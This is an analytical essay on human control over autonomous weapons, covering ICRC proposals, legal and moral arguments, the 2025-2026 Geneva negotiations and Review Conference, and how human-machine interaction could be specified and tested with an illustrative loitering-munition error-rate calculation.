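| Restrict use to situations without civilians or civilian objects | The drones may not choose targets in or beside the town |
| Ensure supervision, timely intervention and deactivation as far as feasible | An operator must be able to call the drones off, or they must destroy or neutralise themselves |

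The restriction on use near civilians would change the brigade's plans most. The brigade could still use the same drones near the town if an operator chose each launcher as a target, because the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that only home in on a target a person has chosen. The rule on supervision is looser than campaign slogans about human control suggest, because the ICRC accepts an automatic mechanism where human intervention is not feasible.

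A "military objective by nature" is an object that contributes to the fighting because of what it is, such as a tank, a warship or a military radar. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status within minutes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

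That August 2026 paper is the current version of the proposal. The ICRC accepted the expert group's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two more provisions so that the text would do more than restate existing law. One would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any others whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that was in the December 2025 draft but had been removed by the summer.

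It gave several reasons for the ban on weapons that target people. Such weapons would be likely to hit civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups could also acquire or modify them, as they have with other weapons.

### The legal argument

IHL assigns its duties to people. The rules on precautions, for instance, address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The NGO Article 36 inferred in 2016 that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack on a specific military objective, in the circumstances at the time. Software that fires at a certain heat pattern carries out a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, and it does not apply the law. This argument would hold however well the software performed, because it concerns who owes the duty.

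Much then depends on how large an "attack" can be. If a month-long search of a province is a single attack, one judgment at launch covers everything the weapon does in that month. The NGO Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the concept this way, until human judgment became too general to protect anybody. The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a target as an attack that begins at activation. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and period. Nobody can do that for a province over a month, so the rule in effect requires tight limits on both area and duration.

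The ICRC also denies that speed excuses a failure to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person step in and prevent civilian harm, the law may require the slower weapon.

The United States does not accept that the law requires meaningful human control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, records the US objection that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term and not a requirement under IHL. A US lawyer could agree that people must make the legal judgments but argue that the commander makes them before launch. Supporters of meaningful human control concede part of this. Article 36 said that the law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow constraint, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits already exist. The legal argument therefore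 supports writing a new rule better than it shows that one already exists.

### The moral argument

The moral argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Article 36 based this argument on proportionality in its first 2013 paper. No formula states how much expected civilian harm is excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgment. Article 36 added that choosing to comply with the law has value only if one is free to break it, and nobody would want to field a machine with that freedom. In its November memo, the group asked whether it is consistent with human dignity to base "kill decisions" on broad parameters applied mechanically. The ICRC relied on ethics as well as law in its 2021 recommendations. ICRC (2022) cites "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" among its grounds for ruling out human targets.

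Better software cannot remove this objection. But if an autonomous weapon one day killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same conditions, a person who still opposed it on moral grounds would have to accept the additional civilian deaths.

The word "decide" is also a problem, because the ICRC itself insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The moral complaint must therefore be the narrower one that nobody decided this particular person should die, even though somebody decided to release the weapon. A gunner who shells a trench may not know who is in it either, but has at least chosen that trench at that moment.

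Applied consistently, the dignity complaint would rule out more than the ICRC proposes to prohibit. A tank is a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's rules could allow an autonomous weapon to destroy one and kill its crew without any person having chosen that tank. The ICRC can defend the distinction between targeting tanks and targeting people on practical grounds, since sensors recognise tanks more reliably than they recognise fighters, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity.

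### The practical argument

Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, so commanders cannot fully foresee or limit its effects. According to the ICRC's position paper, the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a weapon programmed to target utility trucks converted for enemy soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

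People are even harder to describe. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one raising a rifle to fire. Weapons are also less predictable in war than on the test range, because the enemy will hack them, feed them false signals and set out decoys.

The argument from unpredictability, unlike the moral argument, can weaken as evidence accumulates. If tests showed that a weapon behaved predictably against particular targets in a particular setting, unpredictability would no longer be a reason to prohibit that use.

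It is uncertain how much the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover. Its paper lists systems that incorporate machine learning, and some swarms, as likely examples. The ICRC worries most about software that keeps changing after an attack begins. A recognition model that engineers freeze before launch does not change during an attack, though they may be unable to explain each of its outputs. The ban would cover much of modern image recognition if users must be able to explain every output, but many systems could pass if users need only know what the weapon will attack and how often it errs. The ICRC asks that users predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which fits the looser reading better.

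### Tracking and tracing

The lists of components do not explain what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory that does, starting from "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

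Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (2021) makes explicit that "system" here includes the people as well as the machine. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does, so that someone can answer for it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva group in March that users' functional understanding is a key component of meaningful control and that accountability depends on such control.

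Suppose the brigade's drones need approval for every strike. When the software finds a launcher, a light comes on and an officer has eight seconds to press a button. Her screen shows a cropped picture of the object and a confidence score. There is a clinic next to the launcher, which is a strong reason to hold fire, but the picture leaves it out and the software has learned only the shape of launchers. The drone would strike whether or not the clinic was there, so the officer and the drone together fail the tracking condition.

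They also fail tracing. The officer does not know that the software sometimes mistakes harvesters for launchers. The engineer who knows this is unaware that the brigade is using the software in farmland at harvest time. The commander has read only a summary of the test results. Nobody understands the system well enough to answer for what it does. The log will show that the officer pressed the button, and an inquiry may blame her for an error she could not have noticed.

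The same drones could be used without the button, so that no one approves individual strikes. A commander who has studied the tests could send them over an empty stretch of desert for 40 minutes, after reconnaissance has found no civilians, and have engineers set them to break off if anything but a launcher comes into view. This arrangement responds to the presence of bystanders and a person understands it, so it has a better claim to meet both conditions than the arrangement with the button. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, on this theory, control depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how well the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons.

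That result is a problem for campaigners. If a machine could respond reliably to the reasons for sparing someone, and a person understood and answered for it, tracking and tracing alone would give no ground for banning it from targeting people. The theory also leaves open whose moral reasons count, and which ones. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision software, points out in summarising the theory that someone has to settle this. A commander and a villager may give very different answers. The two conditions are more useful for identifying what is wrong with a weapon than for certifying that one is acceptable.

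### Air-defence weapons already in service

A treaty requiring a person to choose every target would seem to outlaw naval guns that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. *Meaningful human command* (2023) asks whether meaningful human control over such fast actions is possible. It suggests thinking in terms of command, which people would exercise through directives they write before deployment.

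Neither Article 36 nor the ICRC proposes a rule that strict. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, so a ship's defence against a salvo could count as a single attack, started when a person switched the gun to automatic. The ICRC notes that such weapons fire at missiles and other projectiles, and that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene. Most operate only where there are no civilians. The ICRC's proposed restrictions therefore largely describe how armed forces already use these weapons, although a supervisor may not have enough time to intervene.

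This reply allows the guns, but it concedes that a person can exercise meaningful control in advance, over targets nobody has yet seen, by switching on a gun under the right conditions. That is close to the American position. The remaining dispute is over where the limits lie. The ICRC would rule out people as targets and keep the weapon away from civilians, whereas the American directive leaves both matters to review.

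### Whether "meaningful" is clearer than "appropriate"

In a later analysis, Article 36 called "meaningful human control" a "placeholder", and in 2016 it acknowledged that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone defined the necessary control. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word expresses a general requirement, while "appropriate" makes the requirement depend on the context. According to Reaching Critical Will, the US delegation has objected that states interpret all these terms differently.

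The components make the term less vague, but each still needs a threshold, such as how much information is adequate or how long is too long. The ICRC avoids part of the problem by proposing rules that do not contain the word "meaningful". An inspector could determine from a weapon's target profile whether it represents people, and usually whether it represents military objectives by nature. But the limits on duration, area and scale have no figures, so a government could formally comply while setting them very high. The proposal is therefore clearer than the American standard about what an autonomous weapon may attack, but only slightly clearer about how closely someone must supervise it.

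### States that would not join

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. If the United States, Russia and Israel did not join, the treaty might mainly restrain countries that were unlikely to build the worst weapons anyway.

Article 36 argued in 2013 that a ban would stigmatise the weapons and make even states outside the treaty less likely to develop and deploy them. Stop Killer Robots says that willing states should go ahead without the others if necessary, and has pointed to a CCW procedure by which a majority of the parties can trigger a negotiating conference. The ICRC cites the large fall in mine casualties since the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but admits that the mines have not been eliminated because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do. It considers the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers more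 successful because states agreed to them before anyone had fielded the weapons.

These precedents help the case for banning autonomous weapons that target people more than the case for restricting other autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, so a ban on targeting people could still come early. A ban on autonomous weapons in general would come late, since Stop Killer Robots itself reports that they have reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up because armies could keep lasers to use against equipment, whereas a force that expects jamming to cut its radio links has a strong military reason to want drones that can choose targets on their own.

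## The case for setting control by context, and the text agreed in Geneva

Some governments want more than the American standard but less than the ICRC's list of prohibitions. They say that people must always have some control over an autonomous weapon, but that the form of control should depend on the weapon, its target and the setting. They say people can exercise this control at any point from the weapon's design to the attack itself. Britain calls this "context-appropriate human involvement". Canada and Norway hold similar views, and the Geneva drafts of 2025 used almost the same words.

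### Why the form of control might vary

The case for setting control by context is that one form of control can make up for the lack of another. Suppose the brigade hunting rocket launchers expects the enemy to jam its radios. Its commander cannot count on calling the drones back, but she can send them over empty hills for 20 minutes instead of over farmland for two hours. If the radio link is reliable, an operator watching live video can safely allow a longer search. If a live link were always required, the first mission would be grounded without protecting anyone. Requiring only a small search area would be too loose near a town.

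At the GGE's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Britain said that the law binds a person, who judges the expected harm and the military advantage, and that measures of control give effect to that judgment. The statement appears in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of automatic transcripts that are not official records. Britain said that some measures apply to the weapon and others to how and where troops use it, and that the context determines which are necessary. It warned that a narrow focus on one moment in a weapon's life would miss important controls. One example would be the engineer's choice of how certain the software must be before it reports a launcher.

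Britain also said that "human mechanisms of control" are only part of what may be needed to comply with the law. This position puts less emphasis on human involvement, although Britain still considered human judgment critical.

The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning. It told the same session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. People can sometimes control those effects through limits they set beforehand. Singapore added that a duty to give effect to human judgment throughout the weapon's operation would be impossible to fulfil in air defence.

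Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that people should exercise control at the time of attack rather than long before it. Its example is proportionality, which someone has to judge in surroundings that change quickly. The objection is strong near a town, where a bus may arrive a minute after launch, but much weaker on the open sea, where a ship's crew has already judged that anything approaching at twice the speed of sound is a missile. This difference supports a rule that varies with context, but only if the rule also limits how much time may pass between the judgment and the strike, which the word "context-appropriate" does not do.

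Nigeria and Bangladesh raised a related worry that if control could be "indirect", governments would count nominal or merely procedural involvement as control.

The middle position differs from the American one in principle because it requires control and lists ways of exercising it. How much the two differ in practice depends on whether states must take the listed measures or may choose among them. Much of the negotiation in Geneva was about this question.

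### From the 2019 principles to the rolling text

The 11 guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019, described in SIPRI's yearbook, already contained this idea. Under one principle, human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should also consider the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon system as a whole when deciding how much interaction to require and of what kind. This is a modest commitment, because an operator who watches a screen interacts with a weapon even if nothing she can do will affect it.

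The group's 2023 report said that states must ensure compliance with the law throughout a weapon's life, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). In 2024 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as governments commented on it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 version treated human control and judgement as essential. In 2025 In den Bosch submitted a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that by September delegations were debating what the phrase meant.

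The NGO Article 36 read the term much as it reads "meaningful human control", as shorthand that needs specific rules to give it substance. According to Reaching Critical Will, the NGO thought the rolling text was providing those rules.

The Netherlands influenced the outcome mainly through its chairmanship. In den Bosch had to find wording that 128 states could accept, so his drafts are poor evidence of what the Dutch government would choose for itself. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, later called the agreement an important step in regulating these weapons.

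### The measures in the December 2025 text

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, records a provisional consensus, with the warning that no part is agreed until the whole text is. Its central sentence is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons within the law. It then lists five measures that states "should" take, among other things, to ensure this.

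The first measure is a responsible chain of command and control. It includes a legal assessment by a human, particularly of how the weapon will identify, select and engage targets, and due regard for ethical considerations. An officer in the brigade would therefore have to assess the attack herself rather than treat the software's output as a legal opinion. The measure doesn't specify when the assessment must take place, so she could make it before launch.

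The second requires those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. They can do so by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out on its own. The brigade might allow its drones to attack only launchers, for two hours, in one valley, and at most four times. These limits are nearly the same as the ICRC's, and the text gives no figures for them.

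The third measure is to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A drone sent to find launchers could presumably choose a new route around a storm, but it could not start attacking supply lorries or cross into the next valley. The word "significantly" leaves difficult cases open. If the software learned in flight that launchers were hidden under nets, and began to treat netted shapes as launchers, it would still be targeting launchers but would have changed how it identified them.

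The fourth measure calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a drone that switches itself off after two hours would satisfy it even if nobody could call the drone off ten minutes after launch. That arguably falls short of NATO's governability principle, because a timer stops the drone whether or not anything has gone wrong.

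The last measure is to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects", to reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC cites this provision as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is broader and could arguably include a farm lorry temporarily carrying rockets.

Under the text, states should also give operators understandable interfaces and training, and should reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The text prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

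The text uses its strongest verbs in the prohibitions, most of which restate existing law. The five measures come closest to explaining what control involves, but they use only "should", so a government could accept the text and treat them merely as good advice.

### How the wording changed in 2026

In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026 and a revised draft on 3 September. By then, the terms for the human role had changed several times.

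| Text | Term for the human role | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human-machine interaction | It can take different forms across a weapon's life |
| Rolling text, November 2024 | Human control and judgement | Control and judgement are essential |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Five measures show how to exercise it |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Constant direct control is not necessarily required |
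| Adopted report, September 2026 | Control and human judgment | "Human" now describes only the judgment |

"Context-appropriate" seems to have dropped out of the main phrase by July. The ICRC's August paper calls the draft's requirement simply "human judgement and control". During the final week the Chair proposed a separate paragraph on contextual factors. Its list, as Israel quoted it, included the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon system as a whole, much as in the 2019 principle. This paragraph may not have survived, since the paragraph numbers Türkiye cited on the last evening suggest that the group had merged or cut a paragraph since the day before. When the Chair and the United States described the adopted report the following week, they spoke of "control and human judgment" without "context-appropriate".

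The reversal of "judgment" and "control" caused a longer argument. Israel, Britain and Japan supported it. Israel said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could imply that people must continuously control a weapon while it operates. It wanted to let people exercise judgment through the weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

Norway, Pakistan, Panama, Canada and Greece preferred the old word order, though most of them said they could accept the new one. Norway said that "human judgment and control" had already been a major concession. Pakistan gave the clearest reason for resisting the change, saying that if the text described only the judgment as human, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. The Pentagon's advisers had faced much the same question in 2019.

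The danger is smaller than the phrase alone suggests, because the Chair's proposal also stated that humans exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the new order for that reason. France said after the adoption that the report reaffirmed human control over autonomous systems.

### When the judgment must be made

A more important dispute concerned the rest of that sentence. Under the Chair's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with IHL.

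Norway objected that, under this wording, a determination before activation would be enough. It said this may be true for some attacks, but the law also requires constant care, and so a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could make its determination in good faith and then have no further duty, regardless of what the weapon did next or whether anybody could restrain it. Israel, by contrast, objected that the wording might require a human determination for each specific use, which in its view IHL does not.

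Ireland had proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore took this to mean constant control. Norway, which supported a version of the proposal, replied that it meant only that if the law requires a judgment at a certain point, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point.

Suppose the brigade's commander checks the valley, finds no civilians and launches the drones. Eight minutes later, a bus stops beside one of the launchers. Under Israel's proposals, the limits she set before launch may count as her control, and the remaining question is whether the attack is lawful. Norway's proposals would require that somebody be able to act on the new facts if the law requires a new judgment. Both governments accept that she need not steer the drones or approve each strike, but they disagree about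 whether she may send a weapon that nobody can stop into a place where civilians might arrive.

Pakistan noted that the United States had moved closer to its position. The US delegation had suggested that people should "give effect" to their judgments, including through measures they take before using the weapon. But according to Pakistan, the two sides still differed on what those words required. If they required only diligence, a careful commander would have done her duty regardless of what the weapon could do. Pakistan also wanted people to have the ability to act.

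### Whether the measures are obligations

The ICRC told the session that all the measures on the Chair's list were necessary for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary. It pointed out that the list was already general and set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

Israel wanted the list to begin with the words "can include, where appropriate". It regarded the measures as practical tools for particular circumstances and said that South Korea, the United States and several others shared this view. Canada also said the measures were not cumulative obligations. A government that favours context-dependent control can therefore agree with the ICRC that some control is always necessary, while agreeing with Israel that no particular measure is always necessary.

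The Chair's opening words for the list were deliberately ambiguous. Norway called them "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan accepted them on similar grounds, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Delegates therefore knew they were leaving open whether the measures were mandatory.

### What the final negotiations removed

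In den Bosch explained his 3 September revisions that day, according to the UN's transcript. He had deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. He also changed a duty to ensure understanding of these weapons into a duty to ensure that people *can* understand them. The new duty is easier to fulfil, since providing a manual might be enough even if nobody reads it.

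The Chair's earlier proposal had already dropped the number of engagements from the list of limits. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway conceded that the broader term "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of attacks was a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

More changes came in the last hours. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of that meeting. In it, Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, and France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters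 among the missing elements. Türkiye had referred to a provision on that subject a few hours before the group adopted the text, so the provision was probably cut or weakened that evening.

That loss matters for governability because a commander whose main control is the limits she sets before launch has little control if the weapon can change them. The case for control in advance therefore depends on this measure more than the case for live supervision does.

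### How much the states agreed on

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Italy's disarmament mission (2026) announced that all 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use.

The most substantive part of the agreement is its description of the weapons. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood that description, and the UN published the transcript. A system counts if it is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended as its main function. It does not count when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or the "specific group of targets". His example of a group was a particular formation that the planners or operators had identified. It is not enough for them to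 choose a class of targets and let the system select from it.

The line is close to the one in the American directive, so the brigade's drones would fall into the same category under both texts. The United States called the agreed description one of the group's two main advances.

Some disagreement remained over borderline cases. On 1 September, according to the UN's transcript, Norway said it understood a specific group to mean targets in the same place at the same time, such as one convoy on one road. On that reading, a tank formation that has scattered before the swarm arrives may no longer be a specific group, and the Chair's statement does not settle that case.

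Governments also agreed on important points about the human role. Those that want a treaty accepted that control need not be constant or direct, and those that oppose one accepted that control and human judgment are necessary for compliance with the law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was an important means of ensuring compliance, but that states should decide on the forms and methods of control themselves. The agreement ends there, because a state could choose a method under which human control stops at launch.

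Other reservations also limit the Geneva text. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that even paragraphs containing the word "must" only reflect each state's existing obligations. The United States similarly holds that IHL already requires the necessary human judgment, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. A state that holds this view can endorse the text without expecting to change its practices.

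The delegations' wording is a small sign of the same problem. A week after the adoption, the United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", while Italy welcomed the recognition of "human judgment and control". Interpretation and loose speech may explain some of the difference, but each delegation used the word order that suited those who share its view.

The consensus is therefore substantive on which weapons the rules should cover and on the principle that people must exercise judgment over their use. It is mostly a matter of shared wording on when they must exercise that judgment and whether they must still be able to stop the weapon afterwards, and the fate of the passengers on the bus would depend on those two points.

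### The General Assembly vote and the Review Conference

Support for negotiations was wide by the autumn. In 2025 the UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC counted 163 states behind the call, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

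A vote of that size shows that only a minority opposes negotiations, but it could not decide the matter in the CCW, where any party can block a decision.

At the preparatory meeting in September, states had already described the mandates they wanted. Austria and South Africa asked for negotiations, and Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any of the outstanding issues. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but would consider combining it with political commitments. France said it would accept less than a negotiating mandate if consensus required it. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. India favoured further structured deliberation. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. There is a fair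 argument for the extra time, since the September text left out several technical issues, but the request also suited the United States because it did not want a treaty.

The Review Conference met from 16 November until early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, but their effort failed, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

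The conference instead gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or take another legal form. Participants chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Opponents of a binding agreement included the United States and Russia, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week, according to WFTV.

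The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She has a point, since the earlier mandate had only asked for elements of an instrument. But the GGE will again need consensus, so the United States or Russia can prevent it from recommending a protocol. States that want a treaty can also refuse to endorse a weaker instrument, but this gives them less leverage, because a deadlock would leave only the existing law in force, which their opponents already consider sufficient.

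## Whether appropriate interaction can be specified and tested

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, defines a requirement as a statement that is necessary, unambiguous, and testable or measurable. NATO's phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" may be necessary, but it is ambiguous, and engineers cannot test or measure a weapon against it. Both researchers work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, but their paper is not official policy. It builds on a NATO project to turn human control into something engineers can design and test.

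### Why a general definition is difficult

The brigade's drones may need little supervision over an empty desert and much more near a town, so approving a drone is of little use unless the approval specifies the setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) similarly has no list of acceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

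Designers, commanders and operators share control with the integrators who connect the developers' product to its users. Chiodo considers integrators important but often neglected. The 2025 NATO Science and Technology Organization report *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* distinguishes real-time from prior control, single from distributed control, and direct from indirect control. A test of one person's share of control can miss a failure of the whole arrangement. For example, a commander may choose a wide search area because she expects the operator to catch mistakes, without knowing that the network delays his video by 20 seconds.

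Labels such as "on the loop" do not distinguish an operator who knows the software's weaknesses from one who has only a cropped picture and a confidence score. Boardman and McNeish call it "nominal human control" when a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no power over the outcome.

Software updates can also change the mistakes that operators learned in training to expect. If engineers retrain the software to recognise launchers under nets, it may mistake more covered lorries for launchers, but the operator's screen will look the same. Boardman and McNeish want reviews to continue after engineers retrain a model or troops take it into a new environment, and they admit that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be hard. They add that people may control each system adequately and still lose control of several systems working together.

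### Eight variables a specification can fix

These difficulties are a much weaker objection to specifying appropriate interaction for one system in one setting than to defining it for all systems. Suppose the brigade uses a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The table gives eight requirements for using it in one valley, all with invented figures.

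| Variable | Requirement | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Mistake no more than 2% of other vehicles for launchers | Trials with local lorries, buses and harvesters show a higher rate |
| Area | Never attack outside the valley | It crosses the boundary when testers feed it false satellite-navigation signals |
| Duration | Stop searching after 15 minutes | It is still searching at minute 16, or a software restart resets the clock |
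| Number of engagements | Make one attack, then wait for new permission | A second munition dives before anyone gives permission |
| Information shown | Show the object and everything within 100 metres | Trained operators overlook more than one in 20 clinics that testers place nearby |
| Time to decide | Give the operator at least 30 seconds with the picture | A request expires sooner, or operators often run out of time |
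| Authority | Let the operator call off an attack without asking anyone | The console rejects her command, or she waits for a superior during an exercise |
| Lost link | Abandon the attack within five seconds | It keeps searching or diving when testers jam the radio |

Engineers can use the machine alone to test the lost link and most of the first four variables, which the Geneva text also lists. Testing information, time and authority requires trials with people, because a tired operator may fail to notice a clinic shown on the screen. Boardman and McNeish expect many acceptance tests to put users in live or simulated conditions and measure their performance along with the system's.

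To be 95% confident that a model's true error rate is below 2%, testers would need about 150 independent trials without a mistake, and for a rate below 0.1%, about 3,000. The trials must also resemble conditions in the valley, since testing a model on 3,000 pictures of the same lorry reveals little about how it handles buses. Strictly speaking, a retrained model needs a full new set of trials.

Narrow limits on a weapon's use can make appropriate interaction easier to specify and test. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) divides control into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the task), context control, predictability and accountability, and points out that controlling the context makes a weapon more predictable. It should also reduce the testing needed, because a weapon confined to a valley with six kinds of vehicle needs fewer trials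 than one used across a whole province.

### A loitering munition over a busy road

The variables affect one another. For example, suppose the brigade keeps one munition searching at all times and launches a replacement whenever one dives. Each hour, the munition encounters 50 vehicles that are not targets. It mistakes 2% of them for launchers and attacks every vehicle it classifies as a launcher. The expected number of wrong engagements is the number of these vehicles encountered per hour, times the hours of searching, times the error rate.

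Over two hours without supervision, the expected number of wrong engagements is 50 × 2 × 0.02, or 2. Over 15 minutes it is 50 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.25, an average of one in every four searches. The shorter search reduces the expected harm by seven-eighths without any change to the software, but it also gives the munition less time to find real launchers.

Human approval would reduce the number further if the operator rejected some of the software's mistakes.

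| Share of mistakes the operator rejects | Expected wrong engagements in two hours | Expected wrong engagements in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (or no approval step) | 2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.025 |

An operator who rejects 87.5% of the mistakes makes a two-hour search as safe as an unsupervised 15-minute search. An operator who approves everything because of automation bias makes the search no safer. The operator may also reject real launchers, and the town would then suffer more rocket fire.

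Her task is harder than the 2% error rate suggests. If one real launcher an hour passes under the munition and the software recognises 90% of launchers, she will receive an average of 0.9 correct alerts and one false alert an hour. More than half of the alerts will be false, even though the software classifies 98% of ordinary vehicles correctly. A test report that gives only the 98% figure would mislead her.

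The calculation assumes that the error rate in the valley will match the rate in the tests, even if the enemy uses decoys or dust covers the camera. It also assumes that traffic will stay at about 50 vehicles an hour, and that the operator's rejection rate will apply to the pictures that fool the software, which may be the ones most likely to fool her as well. If a blurred image leads both her and the software to mistake a crane for a launcher, her success with easier pictures is irrelevant.

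The expected number of wrong engagements does not depend on whether the mistakes are independent, but the chance of having at least one, or several close together, does. If they are independent, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 87% over two hours and 22% over 15 minutes. If the software instead tends to misidentify one model of harvester, there may be no mistakes for weeks and then five in one morning when the harvest begins. This is a reason to limit the number of engagements as well as the time. With one munition and no replacement, there can be at most one wrong engagement, however long the search.

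The same formula can also give a time limit for each search, which varies with context but can still be tested. If the brigade accepts an expected 0.25 wrong engagements per search, it can search for 15 minutes when 50 vehicles an hour use the road. If an evacuation brings 200 vehicles an hour, the limit falls to under four minutes. The formula does not determine whether 0.25 is acceptable, and it counts a bus full of people the same as an empty lorry, so someone still has to make the judgments that IHL requires.

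### What NATO, Britain and the United States require

NATO's most direct attempt to specify human control came from HFM-330, a research group that worked for four years and included specialists from the United States, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia. The group built on six dimensions of human control: the person's freedom of choice, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Boardman and McNeish describe these dimensions as matters of degree.

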